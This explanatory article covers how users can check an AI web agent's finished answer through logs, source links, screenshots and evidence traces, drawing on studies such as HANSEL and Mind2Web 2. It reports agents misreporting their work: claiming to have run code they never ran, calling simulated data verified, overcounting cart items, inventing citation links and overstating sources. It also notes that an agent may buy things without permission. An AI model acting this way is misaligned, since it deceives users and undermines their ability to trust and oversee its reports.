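# How users can check an AI web agent's answer after it has finished

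## What does a user need to check when a web agent has finished?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating websites, using a large language model connected to a browser. It searches, clicks, types, sets filters, reads the pages that load, and then reports a result. People use web agents for online tasks they could do themselves but would rather not, such as comparing prices, finding a flight, filling in a form, or booking a table.

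The user is often away while the agent works. OpenAI's current browsing agent runs on a separate computer in the cloud, and a task can continue after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of the twelve people observed using a browsing agent wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back to review. A returning user finds an answer and some record of how the agent reached it. Researchers call judging the answer at that point post-hoc verification.

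### Steps and trajectories

Any record of a run is made from the run's steps. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, a paper about a tool for checking web agents, write a step as

s = (o, r, a, u)

The observation, o, is whatever the agent's software passed to the model about the current page (often the page's code or a structured list of its elements), sometimes with an error message from the previous action. The reasoning, r, is the text the model wrote about the observation and what to try next. The action, a, is one of a fixed set of browser operations with its parameters, such as a click on element 24 or a search for "Detroit apartments". The address, u, is that of the page where the action took place. A trajectory is the ordered list of all steps in one run, T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩.

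The reasoning needs some caution because it is generated text and may not match what actually produced the next action. Researchers call the degree of match "faithfulness". The address may not capture the page state, meaning the search terms, filters, sort order and scroll position that the agent had set, so two people can open the same address and see different results.

Zhang and colleagues also group consecutive steps at one address into a single page visit. If the agent leaves and later returns, they count that as a new visit.

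### An apartment in the wrong city

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to find the cheapest apartment for a student in Detroit on the listings site Apartments.com. The agent has to search for Detroit, apply the site's student filter, sort by price from low to high, and report the top listing. In the run they show, the agent took 14 steps over 6 page visits. It applied the student filter and sorted by price correctly, but it searched Highland Park, a small separate city that Detroit surrounds.

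In such a case, the user receives a street address (10 Ferris St. in the paper) that looks like a good answer. The results page behind it would look good too, with student housing listed in ascending order of price. The only sign of the mistake is the place name in the location box. The mistake is harder to find than to fix, since the user only needs to change the location and can leave the other settings alone.

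### Three separate questions

To decide whether to ring the landlord, a user needs to check whether the answer is true, whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether the answer came from what the agent read.

For the Detroit run, the answers are no, no and yes. The agent took its listing from a results page it had opened. A user who follows a link, finds the apartment and sees the right rent confirms that the answer has a source, but does not learn whether Detroit has a cheaper student apartment.

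Whether an agent's answer is correct is also a separate question from how well it carried out the steps. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, call these the outcome and the process of a run. They tested research agents built on three OpenAI models on 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. For each question they wrote a checklist of required steps, such as looking up a race calendar before naming the next race. An agent's compliance score was the share of the checklist it satisfied, with more weight on the riskier omissions. The GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 70.2 out of 100 for compliance and answered 33.3% of the questions correctly, while the o3-mini agent scored only 44.3 for compliance but answered 40.0% correctly. That accuracy gap is a single question, so it doesn't show that skipping steps improves accuracy, but a correct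 answer was clearly poor evidence of a sound process.

One task from the same study shows the mismatch in both directions. The agent had to find the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over the age of 28 in a particular 2012 race, which it had to identify from a driver's radio remark during the previous race. GPT-4.1-mini had the best compliance score of the three, 97, but got the total wrong because it made an error in working out which drivers qualified. GPT-4.1 got the total right, but it added up the points itself when the checklist required a code tool. That lapse wouldn't matter in a pub quiz, but a user would want the tool used to calculate a medical dose.

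Some tasks have no fixed correct answer. Whether a restaurant recommendation is good, for example, depends on what the user wants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants' ideas of a correct result were subjective and often shifted during the task. One participant noticed an error but decided the result was acceptable anyway. For these tasks, the user needs to know which alternatives the agent considered and why it rejected them.

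### The common kinds of error

Most of the errors in these studies are failures to do what the user asked. The clearest example is using the wrong filter or sort order. In two of the faulty runs in Zhang and colleagues' user study, the agent failed to pick out the discussion with the most replies or the latest post on a topic. Searching the wrong place, as in the Detroit example, is also a failure of this kind.

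Users also need to check whether the agent skipped a step. Gritta and colleagues saw agents take an answer from a paper's abstract without reading the paper, take it from a caption without analysing the image, and omit a final check that the instructions called for. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled through the appetizer section, although its heading was in view, so the list could be incomplete even if every entry was accurate.

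An agent can also misread a page after going to the right place with the right settings. It might take the wrong figure from a long document, multiply by the wrong quantity, or name a product as the cheapest when a cheaper one is listed. The agent's steps look correct at a glance even though the answer is false, so the user has to compare the answer with the words or numbers on the page.

An answer from memory is a problem because the user can't trace it to a source. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it was answering from "domain knowledge", and it did not base its answer on any page it had visited. The bar it named might well be right, but a user could not tell from the run. Simulated actions are a more troubling variant. In the Formula 1 task, o3-mini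 made up the next race instead of checking the calendar, then wrote as if it had run the code to add up the points, without running it.

Some errors never appear in the answer. Google warns in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for the Chrome browser's agent, that the agent may complete a purchase without permission, put the wrong quantity of an item in the cart, or confirm that a task is done when it is not. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Gritta and colleagues describe the case of an agent that visits the wrong website, possibly a malicious one, and still returns the correct answer.

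For tasks that change something in the world, the user has to look at the thing that was supposed to change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a participant who was ordering a pizza and added two side dishes to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two new items.

### How often the answer is wrong

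Checking an agent's answers is more useful when the agent fails more often. Zhang and colleagues analysed runs from a public leaderboard for AI agents, choosing the top-performing model on each of two benchmarks at the time of their study. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, reached 38.8% accuracy on AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming research tasks on the open web. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks across 136 websites. With accuracy this low, users of either system would have had good reason to check every answer.

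Both models date from 2025, however, and the paper, published in 2026, gives no success rate for a newer agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, among those that now power its agent. Today's failure rate on these tasks is probably well below 60%, but the 2025 figures cannot show how far below. Even if the failure rate were much lower, users would still need a check, because they have to decide whether to trust the particular answer they received. A lower failure rate does justify putting less effort into the check when little is at stake.

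### Five kinds of record

A user who does check will be working from one or more of five kinds of record.

- A full log is the trajectory as shown to a reader, with nothing selected or removed. For the Detroit run it would hold all 14 steps.
- A source link is the address of a page that the agent visited or cites, without the state the page was in. A link to the apartment site may open with no student filter and no price sort.
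- A screenshot is a picture of a page as it stood at one moment of the run.
- A generated summary is text in which a language model describes what the agent did and why its answer holds. The agent's closing message often does this job.
- An evidence trace is the subset of pages and passages on which the answer rested, in order, linked to the answer and shown in context.

In an evidence trace, an evidence page is a visited page that a reader needs in order to trace the answer, and an evidence snippet is the exact text or setting on that page that matters. In the Detroit example, the HANSEL tool reduced the six page visits to three evidence pages, with the relevant parts highlighted in red. HANSEL uses a language model to select them and restores the page state by replaying the agent's recorded actions on the live page.

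### What current products show

The makers' documentation suggests that ordinary users get only part of this. OpenAI's browsing agent is now a feature of ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. Users follow progress in the conversation. OpenAI advises them to check website addresses, screenshots and confirmation requests, and to check the result and its sources before relying on it. The help page does not describe a full log that users can open after the run.

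The agent's predecessor, ChatGPT agent, was in some respects more open. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted catalogue AI Agent Index, noted that the product displayed its reasoning and an action trace covering all activity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which now says the product is no longer available, states that outputs came with source links or screenshots, and that the screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them. Employers saw less, because the compliance logs OpenAI offered to organisations included the conversation but not the individual actions or the reasoning.

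Google's agents leave different records depending on where the browsing happens. Chrome's auto browse works in the user's own browser. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) reported that at its launch in January 2026, a side panel displayed each step as the agent took it. Google says the user can afterwards reread the chat on an activity page and find the visited sites in the Chrome history, where an icon marks them as the agent's. That history is in effect a list of source links, so it would show that the agent had been on Apartments.com, but not necessarily which city it had searched.

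Gemini Agent works in a remote browser instead, and Google keeps screenshots of what it does. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that anyone who shares such a chat also shares these screenshots. A third Google product, Gemini Spark, can use either the user's own Chrome or a remote browser. It lists a task under "Recent tasks" while auto browse is working on it. However, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* notes that if the user stops the browsing in Chrome, the agent may continue in a remote browser. Pages it opens there would presumably not appear in the user's own history.

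Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that operates from a side panel. Anthropic lists taking screenshots among the things the extension needs permission to do. Screenshots are part of how the agent sees a page, but we can't tell from this what the user can look at later.

Research systems show users more. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, displays the plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a series of screenshots and a final summary. Users can click an icon beside an action to see the matching screenshot. None of the product help pages describes a full evidence trace. HANSEL provides one, but it is a prototype that its makers have tested on stored runs. In practice, most users get an agent's closing message, some links and perhaps some screenshots.

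### Three statistical measures

Studies of how good these records are, or how well a program can judge them, use a few standard statistics. Precision is the share of the items a system selected that belong, and recall is the share of the items that belong that the system selected. If a program selected four of the six Detroit page visits as evidence, including all three that a reader needs, its precision would be 75% and its recall 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 86%.

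Someone must first decide which items really belong, and usually two people do this independently. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. Two annotators for Zhang and colleagues judged whether 532 extracted snippets were valid evidence and agreed on 484 of them, or 91%, but kappa, which makes this correction, was only 0.63. Most of the snippets were valid, so two people who said "valid" most of the time without looking would have agreed on roughly 76%.

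## What does the full log show, and why do readers miss errors in it?

The full log of the Detroit search would contain the mistake, but perhaps only as a few words in one of its 14 entries.

### Inside a log entry

Each log entry holds an observation, the agent's reasoning, an action and a page address. The observation is often hard for a person to read. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, it is a numbered list of page elements that includes a link with an empty title, a bare container and a text box. Actions refer to these elements by number, so an entry may give an action only as "click(index=24)". The reader then has to find element 24 in the observation to learn whether the agent clicked a filter, a menu or an advertisement.

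The reasoning is easier to follow because the model writes it in ordinary sentences. For example, when a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) blocks a page, the agent may write that its last goal failed and that it will try a different search.

In the Detroit run, the error would be visible in the entry where the agent set the location. If the agent typed the place name, "Highland Park" would appear in the action. If it picked a suggestion from a drop-down list, the action might give only an element number, and the name would be in the observation. The later entries would look the same as in a correct run. To notice the error, the reader also has to know, or stop to look up, that Highland Park is not a neighbourhood of Detroit.

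### How much of a log bears on the answer

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a log a reader needs. They used 96 of the 2025 models' leaderboard runs, 22 by o3 on AssistantBench and 74 by Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web. Both models operated the browser through an open-source program called browser-use. The researchers left out runs in which the agent gave no answer or never used the web, as well as open-ended tasks with no single right answer.

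Two researchers independently read every run and marked each step as evidence or not. A step counted as evidence if a reader needed its content, or the state of the page at that point, to trace how the agent had reached its answer. Search terms, filters and sort orders could count, as well as the facts in the answer. The researchers excluded blocked pages, cookie notices, scrolling, repeated information and plans the agent later gave up. A page visit counted as evidence if it included at least one evidence step. The researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.803 for steps and 0.878 for pages, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

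| Average per run | AssistantBench (o3) | Online-Mind2Web (Claude Sonnet 4) | All 96 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 9.27 | 13.15 | 12.26 |
| Evidence steps | 2.00 | 3.42 | 3.09 |
| Page visits | 6.64 | 4.74 | 5.18 |
| Evidence pages | 1.64 | 2.36 | 2.20 |

About a quarter of the steps and 42% of the page visits were evidence. Most of the rest were home page loads, failed clicks and unsuccessful searches. Zhang and colleagues describe a shopping agent that keeps rewording its search and switching between lists and product pages without getting closer to an answer. The log records each attempt, including its clicks and the model's comment.

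The exact share depends partly on the counting rules. When an agent opened a menu and then chose a filter, the researchers counted only the step that showed the filter in place, and a looser rule would have produced a higher figure. They also treated abandoned plans as irrelevant. That makes sense for tracing an answer, but a user checking whether the agent gave up on the right website too early would need those steps. Newer agents may waste fewer steps or take on longer tasks, so the share could have risen or fallen since 2025.

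Reading carefully enough to label the runs took about 20 hours of work, or a little over 12 minutes per run. Few people would spend that long checking an apartment search they could repeat themselves in less time.

### What people do with a log

In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI. All twelve knew about AI agents, but none had used this one. The researchers had them run three tasks at once to encourage multitasking, and participants could step in while the agent worked. The results therefore reflect what the person and the agent did together, including some supervision during the run as well as checking afterwards.

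Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were as follows:

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart went wrong in one of nine attempts.
- Collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten.
- Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in ten of twelve.

The aquarium task shows how readers can miss an error. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, but neither did so by reading back through the log. Magentic-UI prompted one about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

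Few participants read the log from beginning to end. Four focused on the final result, and four looked further only when something in the result seemed unlikely. Checking only what seems unlikely is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss an estimated youth price, which looks like any other price. Three participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One of them said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not on the official website.

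Nine of the twelve people found the log's text, plans or screenshots too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. One said that after missing the point at the time, "it's hard for me to go back".

Reading the steps can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a follow-up study by the same team, twelve people judged finished runs and could read both the full log and a condensed view of it. Six accepted a wrong answer because, they said, the agent's process had looked reasonable, as it would in the Detroit run.

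Some people use the log as instructions for redoing the task. In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, one of the two interfaces offered the agent's answer, source links and a step-by-step log. Participants who reached the right answer with it often switched between the log and their own browser, and these moves made up 18.8% of all the switches the researchers recorded. One participant repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. This can expose a wrong setting, but the user redoes much of the work they had handed to the agent. Participants opened the log first in only 7 of the 42 successful checks with that interface.

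### What the browser recorded and what the model wrote

Some parts of a log deserve more trust than others. The page address, the command sent to the browser and the copy of the page come from the browser or the software that drives it. The model wrote the reasoning, and it may also have written the plain-language description of each step and the summaries of groups of steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents. It treats the list of executed commands as an independent record, because the agent does not write it, and checks the agent's plans and reports against it.

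For example, the log entry that overcounted the pizza order was the agent's claim about the cart. Only the cart page showed what the restaurant's website had accepted.

A recorded command proves only that the software sent it. To find out whether the command worked, the reader has to look at the next observation. If the agent selected "Student" on the apartment site, for instance, the next copy of the page should show that filter switched on. A success message is weaker evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs, found that some agents gave a tool a dummy value, such as a placeholder in place of a Google Maps access key, and the tool still reported success.

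The final answer in a log may not come from the agent. The same researchers searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that includes a web surfer, for signs of a crash. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. These were test runs with a particular experimental script, so the rate is weak evidence about consumer products. Still, readers have reason to check that some step in the log leads to the answer.

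### What a full log leaves out

A "full" log contains only what its software was set up to record, which may be less than everything that happened. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems record different things. Some keep the inputs and results of each operation, while others also keep timings, costs, the agent's reasoning or the permissions it had. A log that records only the name, time and status of each operation would show that the agent searched the apartment site but not which city it searched for.

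Logs often lack the agent's full reasoning, because they can hold only what the system exposes, which may be a shortened version. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions with coding agents and found separate "thinking" entries in only 670 of them. The typical entry was 40 characters long, about the length of a short sentence, which suggested to them that the logs held summaries rather than the full reasoning.

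Readers also easily miss choices the agent makes by doing nothing. On the aquarium's website, a visitor claims the price for Washington residents by ticking a box. The agent left the box empty, which assumed the user was not a resident, so there was no click to record. A reader could find this assumption only by noticing the empty box in a copy of the page, or by already knowing that residents pay a different price.

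### Contradictions that agents passed over

A log can contain evidence against the agent's answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs from two public collections. The runs came from systems in which several agents share a task, and most of the tasks were questions from GAIA and AssistantBench.

A separate instance of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, linking each event to a particular step so that others could check it. The researchers did not choose the runs at random, and they have no figure for how well the records agree with human judgement. As a partial check, they compared 88 of the records with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. In 59% of cases, the step where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of the human label. Perfect agreement was not the aim,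 because the start of an error and the step that decides the failure are slightly different things, but the results are best read as estimates.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received this information but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

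These figures about agents suggest that the log of a failed run often contains a contradiction that a user could find. They don't show whether users would find it, because the study did not test human readers. The sample also contains no successful runs. Logs of correct answers might contain contradictions too, so a user who finds one has a reason to look closer but can't conclude that the answer is wrong.

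Errors are harder to find when they occur long before their effects become visible. In the runs from the larger collection, the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible two-thirds of a run later. A user reading backwards from the answer would have to get through most of the log to reach the error.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, found a similar difficulty among 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for periods ranging from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 struggled to work out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. Another caught a single faulty line of code only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

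Suh and colleagues argue that a log's order makes it hard to use, as well as its length. A log lists events in the order they happened, but the reader may want to compare two results or find out why the agent dropped an option. The reader then has to find entries that are far apart and remember what each one contained. Web searches are usually much shorter than these research runs, but a user faces a small version of the same task when comparing the city in the request with the city in the search box.

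### Log viewers for developers

Several tools make logs easier to navigate, but most of them are made for people who build agents. LangSmith, for example, displays a run as a nested set of operations and labels each one with details such as its type and the model used. AgentOps, which *XAgen* (2025) used as a comparison for its own tool, tracks measures such as running time and the amount of text the model processed. Developers need this information to find out why an agent is slow, expensive or broken, but it doesn't help a user check the agent's answer, such as whether the apartment it found is in Detroit.

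Developers and users also have different reasons for looking for errors. A developer wants to find the faulty part of the program and fix it for future runs, while a user needs to know whether to rely on one answer. A nested list of model calls suits the developer, who can change each call, but the user is more likely to think in terms of web pages, prices and dates.

Even people with technical training find logs difficult. *DiLLS* (2026), which presents another diagnostic tool, found that developers commonly read through the original logs and that diagnosis often takes substantial effort. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) says that typical failure logs often run to hundreds of lines and are nearly impossible for non-technical readers to understand, though this is the paper's opening claim, not a measured result.

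In *AgentStepper* (2026), twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a coding agent's run. Half used the raw logs and half used an interactive debugger. The median score was 64% with the logs and 67% with the debugger, a difference too small, with six people in each group, to show that the debugger improved understanding. Both groups missed about a third of the marks, even though they had been asked to study the run closely.

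A better layout may help in other cases. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of 20 people with experience of coding agents, reports that a visual version of a run helped people find errors more accurately and quickly than the agent's ordinary text output did. Suh and colleagues built a viewer that shows a run as a branching tree, including the options the agent rejected. Fourteen researchers compared it with a standard chat workspace that gave access to the same full log. They rated the agent's decisions as clearer and the work as less demanding with the tree, but these ratings don't measure how many errors they caught.

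## What can a user confirm from source links?

A source link is quicker to check than a log because the user only has to click it and read a web page. How much the user can confirm from that page depends on whether the link is attached to the whole answer, one claim or one quoted passage.

### Lists, citations and quotations

Some products, such as Chrome with its history, give users a flat list of the pages an agent visited. When the browser compiles the list, the user can be confident that the agent opened those pages, but can't tell which of them the answer came from. Fewer than half of the page visits that Zhang and colleagues labelled were evidence, so a user opening every page on such a list would waste more than half their clicks.

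A citation is a link attached to one claim, usually as a small number after a sentence. The user can open the page and look for that claim. But when a citation comes at the end of a passage, the user has to guess whether it also covers the uncited sentences before it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, an audit of AI-written research reports, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) assumed that it covers all of them, because models often cite that way.

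If the link comes with a quoted passage, the user can search the page for the exact words, which takes seconds even on a long page. If the words are missing, either the page has changed or the model made up the quotation. Some software lowers the risk of made-up quotations by recording where each passage came from. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, returns the position of the supporting text in the source document. The rest of the page may still limit or contradict an exact quotation.

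### Why a link may not reopen what the agent saw

A web address specifies where the browser can fetch a page but doesn't contain a copy of it. When the user clicks a link, the browser requests that address and sends any cookies, which are small pieces of data the website stored in that browser on an earlier visit. The website builds a page in response, and scripts (programs that run inside the page) may then change what it displays. The agent's settings reappear only if the address, cookies, website or scripts still supply them.

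In the Detroit search, the agent mistakenly set the location to Highland Park, filtered for student apartments and sorted the results by price. Many websites store such settings in the URL. If the apartment site stored all three, the link would reopen the Highland Park listings with the cheapest student apartment at the top. The user might also notice the wrong city in the URL.

Other websites use a script to filter or sort results without changing the URL. The link might then open the Highland Park listings without the student filter and in the site's usual order. The apartment the agent found could be far down the page, and the user might wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to sort by price.

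A website can also keep settings in cookies or in a user's account. If the agent worked in a remote browser, its cookies stayed there, so the link might bring up the user's last search instead of the agent's. A page the agent saw while signed in may open as a login form.

If a link's address contains no place name, the site may choose a location based on the user's internet connection. A student in Detroit might then follow the link, see Detroit listings, and miss the agent's only mistake, which was searching the wrong city.

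Even if the link restores every setting, the listings may have changed. The landlord may have rented out the apartment or raised the rent. If the user finds a cheaper one, they can't tell whether the agent overlooked it or whether it was listed later.

The agent might instead link to the page for the apartment it chose. That page depends less on settings and probably gives the full postal address, so a careful user could notice that the apartment isn't in Detroit. But the page couldn't show whether the apartment was the cheapest.

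### How often links open

A link may also fail to open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten AI systems cited when answering a set of research questions. Two were deep research systems, which search many pages and write a long report with citations, and the other eight were language models with a search tool. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses failed to open, depending on the system. The researchers did not count pages that refused their automated request, because nearly all of these opened in a real browser.

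The researchers then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed. If it had none, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address.

Depending on the system, 0% to 6.6% of links pointed to real pages that had since vanished, and 3.0% to 13.3% pointed to apparently invented addresses. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system had once led to real pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the most dead links, and most of those had no archived copy.

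Rao and colleagues also checked 168,021 links from answers by three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, to questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links failed, and the failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

The split between vanished and invented pages is less certain than the total. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone copied it would count as invented. The researchers call their estimate of invented addresses a lower bound, but such miscounts would make it too high. The figures also don't show how fast web pages vanish, because they don't include how long each page had been online or how long it had been gone.

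A test of whether a link opens also misses pages that are still online but have changed. Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified 57 tasks in *Mind2Web 2*, a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, that explicitly depended on a date or on changeable information such as prices. They left out tasks whose answers change very quickly, such as exchange rates. For everyday questions about prices and availability, the cited page therefore seems especially likely to change after the agent answers.

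An agent sometimes visits the right page but reports the wrong address. Gou and colleagues found this repeatedly with Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI. In one task, it reached the correct fellowship page but gave the user a link that differed from the real one by a few words. A user who tried only the link would think the agent had made up its source.

### How often the page supports the claim

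Citations are much more likely to link to a working page on the right subject than to a page that supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 language models in the same kind of research agent on a set of 130 questions. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. The table gives the results for five of the models.

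| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 commercial models, the median rate of support was 54%. A user who checks only that the link opens and the page looks relevant would accept many citations that don't support the claim.

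More searching made citations less likely to support their claims. With a limit of two tool calls (operations such as a search), 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims. With a limit of 150, only 16.7% did. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still opened and the pages were still relevant, so a user would have seen no outward sign of the decline.

These scores measure whether a reader could confirm a claim from the cited page, not whether the claim is true. The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page didn't mention it, even if another page would have confirmed it. The rule about uncited sentences probably also lowered the scores, because it led the judge to check some sentences against a page the model hadn't meant to cite for them.

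Relevance and support are easy to confuse, even for automatic judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that judges disagreed about relevance most often when a page covered the right topic but didn't match the facts. This was partly because the judges were asked whether a relevant page provided "supporting information".

Results for finished products are just as mixed. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to public AI search and deep research products and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. They split each answer into statements and built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if statement i cites source j, and 0 otherwise. In the support grid, Fᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports statement i. They defined citation accuracy as the share of citations that point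 to a supporting page:

accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

For example, if an answer has seven citations and four of them point to a supporting page, its citation accuracy is 57%. Ordinary AI search products scored between 39.8% (GPT-4.5) and 68.3% (You.com), and GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1%. Liu and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that AI search engines often cited inaccurately.

The support grid also shows which statements have no support from any listed source. For the four ordinary search products, these were 23.1% to 47.0% of the relevant statements. For deep research, the share ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%, because every accurate citation belongs to a supported statement. Both figures could be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that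 the researchers had classed as irrelevant. The judge's decisions also correlated only moderately with human checks (0.62).

### Claims with no link

Many claims have no citation to check. The ordinary search products that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested averaged 0.4 or 0.5 citations per statement, so at least half of the statements had none. Some of those were introductions or closing remarks that didn't need a source, but such remarks made up only 15% to 25% of the text. The deep research modes of Perplexity and Gemini averaged 0.2, so roughly 80% or more of their statements had no citation.

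A long source list can make an answer look thoroughly researched even when the answer doesn't cite most of the sources. You.com's deep research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average and left two-thirds of them uncited, so users can't tell what most of the pages were for.

Browsing agents may be worse at citing than search products. Gou and colleagues told Operator to support every claim with a link, but it often left links out. They suggest that developers trained such agents to navigate websites, which doesn't require citations.

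### Checking an answer claim by claim

Gou and colleagues' benchmark breaks each task into simple yes-or-no checks arranged in a tree, a method that a user could copy on a small scale. One task asks for five white pieces of furniture from IKEA, including a wardrobe, for a total of $200 to $600. The checks for the wardrobe are whether it comes from IKEA, whether its price is accurate, whether it is white and whether it has two doors.

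A program extracts each item, price and link from the agent's answer. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then compares each claim with the text and a screenshot of the cited page. The wardrobe counts as correct only if it passes all four checks. The answer gets partial credit for the five pieces of furniture, so three correct pieces score 0.6. The budget is a critical condition, so the whole answer scores zero if the total is too high.

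The program's checks were reliable. A person repeated 720 of them and disagreed with the program on 35. On review, 27 of the disagreements were the person's mistakes and seven were the program's. In four of those seven, the information was in a collapsed section of the page that the program had not opened. This is another case of lost page state, and a user who doesn't expand the section would miss the same evidence.

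The researchers also examined the kinds of error in answers they had collected for 30 of the tasks between April and June 2025. OpenAI's deep research system gave an invalid link, or a page that didn't support the answer, in 23% of tasks. The other systems they examined did so in at least half. Newer systems may do better.

### When every citation is true

Suppose an agent compares the rents of five student apartments in Detroit, names the cheapest and links to every listing. The user can open the links to confirm that the agent copied each rent correctly. If the next page of results has a cheaper apartment and the agent never loaded that page, the answer is still wrong, but the user can't tell from the links. To confirm that an apartment is the cheapest, the user needs to know what the agent searched and how far through the results it went.

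Mind2Web 2 has this limit as well. It avoided words such as "cheapest" and "list all" unless a fixed set of sources could settle the question. It also required each claim to be verifiable on a single page. Its high accuracy therefore applies to claims that are suited to checking by citation, and the Detroit question would be much harder to check this way.

A conclusion can also go further than its sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing". A smoothed claim has some support from several pieces of evidence, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In one example, a report claimed that a type of image-recognition model was less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones). The cited documents showed that these models could be more prone to it when training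 data was scarce.

In a test for smoothing, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. A language model then scored each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one set of research questions, 29% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 scored 3 or more, as did 52% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a human reviewer agreed with the model on only 62% of the claims it had scored 3 or more. Even so, smoothing seems to be common in current systems, and a user who stops reading after finding a supporting sentence will miss it.

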